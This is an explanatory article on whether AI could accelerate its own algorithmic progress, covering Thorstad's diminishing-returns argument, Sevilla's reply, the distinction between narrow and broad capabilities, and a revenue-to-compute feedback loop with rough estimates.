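*Summary* (Harris, 2024) describes why the philosopher David Thorstad doubts that more computing power brings proportionally more intelligence. He notes that the number of transistors in leading circuits rose about 33 million-fold between 1972 and 2022, but computers did not become 33 million times as intelligent. He also cites Thompson and colleagues, who found that exponential growth in computing power improved chess programs and weather forecasts only linearly.

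Jaime Sevilla of Epoch AI replied that standard growth models predict accelerating growth even when ideas get much harder to find, provided that AI can do most kinds of work and growing output pays for more AI workers. Thorstad answered that he had presented diminishing returns as one of five reasons for doubt, not as decisive, and that he found the opposing arguments too weak to overcome those reasons. He also objected that Sevilla was discussing the economy, not intelligence, and that growth at a higher but constant rate is not acceleration.

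Slow growth on an intelligence scale doesn't settle whether the feedback is strong enough, because the choice of scale is partly arbitrary. If Epoch AI halved every score on its index, each point would take twice as much computing growth but would also add twice as much to research, so the feedback loop would be just as strong. Thorstad's objection therefore matters most if extra capability does little for research, the effect Cunningham and colleagues had the least evidence about. Thorstad makes a stronger point against the philosopher David Chalmers, who argued that greater intelligence brings at least a proportional increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. Harris explains that examples of this at one level don't show that it holds at every level.

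### Narrow skills

AI could also speed up its own research without becoming equally good at other work. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which help find better algorithms, from broad ones, which produce economic value. Only the narrow ones have to improve for algorithmic progress to keep speeding itself up.

They consider this narrow acceleration more likely in the near term, because a computer can check a faster algorithm or a mathematical proof more easily than a business strategy. For broad capabilities to accelerate too, better algorithms would have to keep improving them strongly enough. A shortage of suitable data could prevent this, so productivity statistics could stay almost unchanged while algorithms improved faster and faster. However, a narrow system might also discover a way of learning that helps with everything else.

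### When revenue buys more computing

The calculations so far hold computing fixed, as the strict definition of self-sustaining acceleration requires. Cunningham and colleagues add the economic loop, using a 2026 paper by Tom Davidson, Basil Halperin, Thomas Houlden and Anton Korinek. Revenue can pay for training compute and data to make the next model more capable, or for experiments and AI researchers to help find better algorithms. Progress accelerates if these effects and AI's direct contribution to research add up to more than 1.

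With the fourfold productivity gain, the direct contribution had a strength of 0.56. If extra money bought only training compute, that spending would have to add the remaining 0.44 to reach 1. Each index point would then have to raise a company's budget by about 7% (0.44 ÷ 6.5). The required increase would be smaller if some of the money also supported research.

Nobody has measured how much an extra point adds to a company's budget. Revenue at AI companies has grown about threefold a year, but investors supply much of the money the companies spend, so budgets depend on investors' expectations as well as on revenue. The economic loop is slower than a software loop because it requires building data centres. Local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 US data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026.
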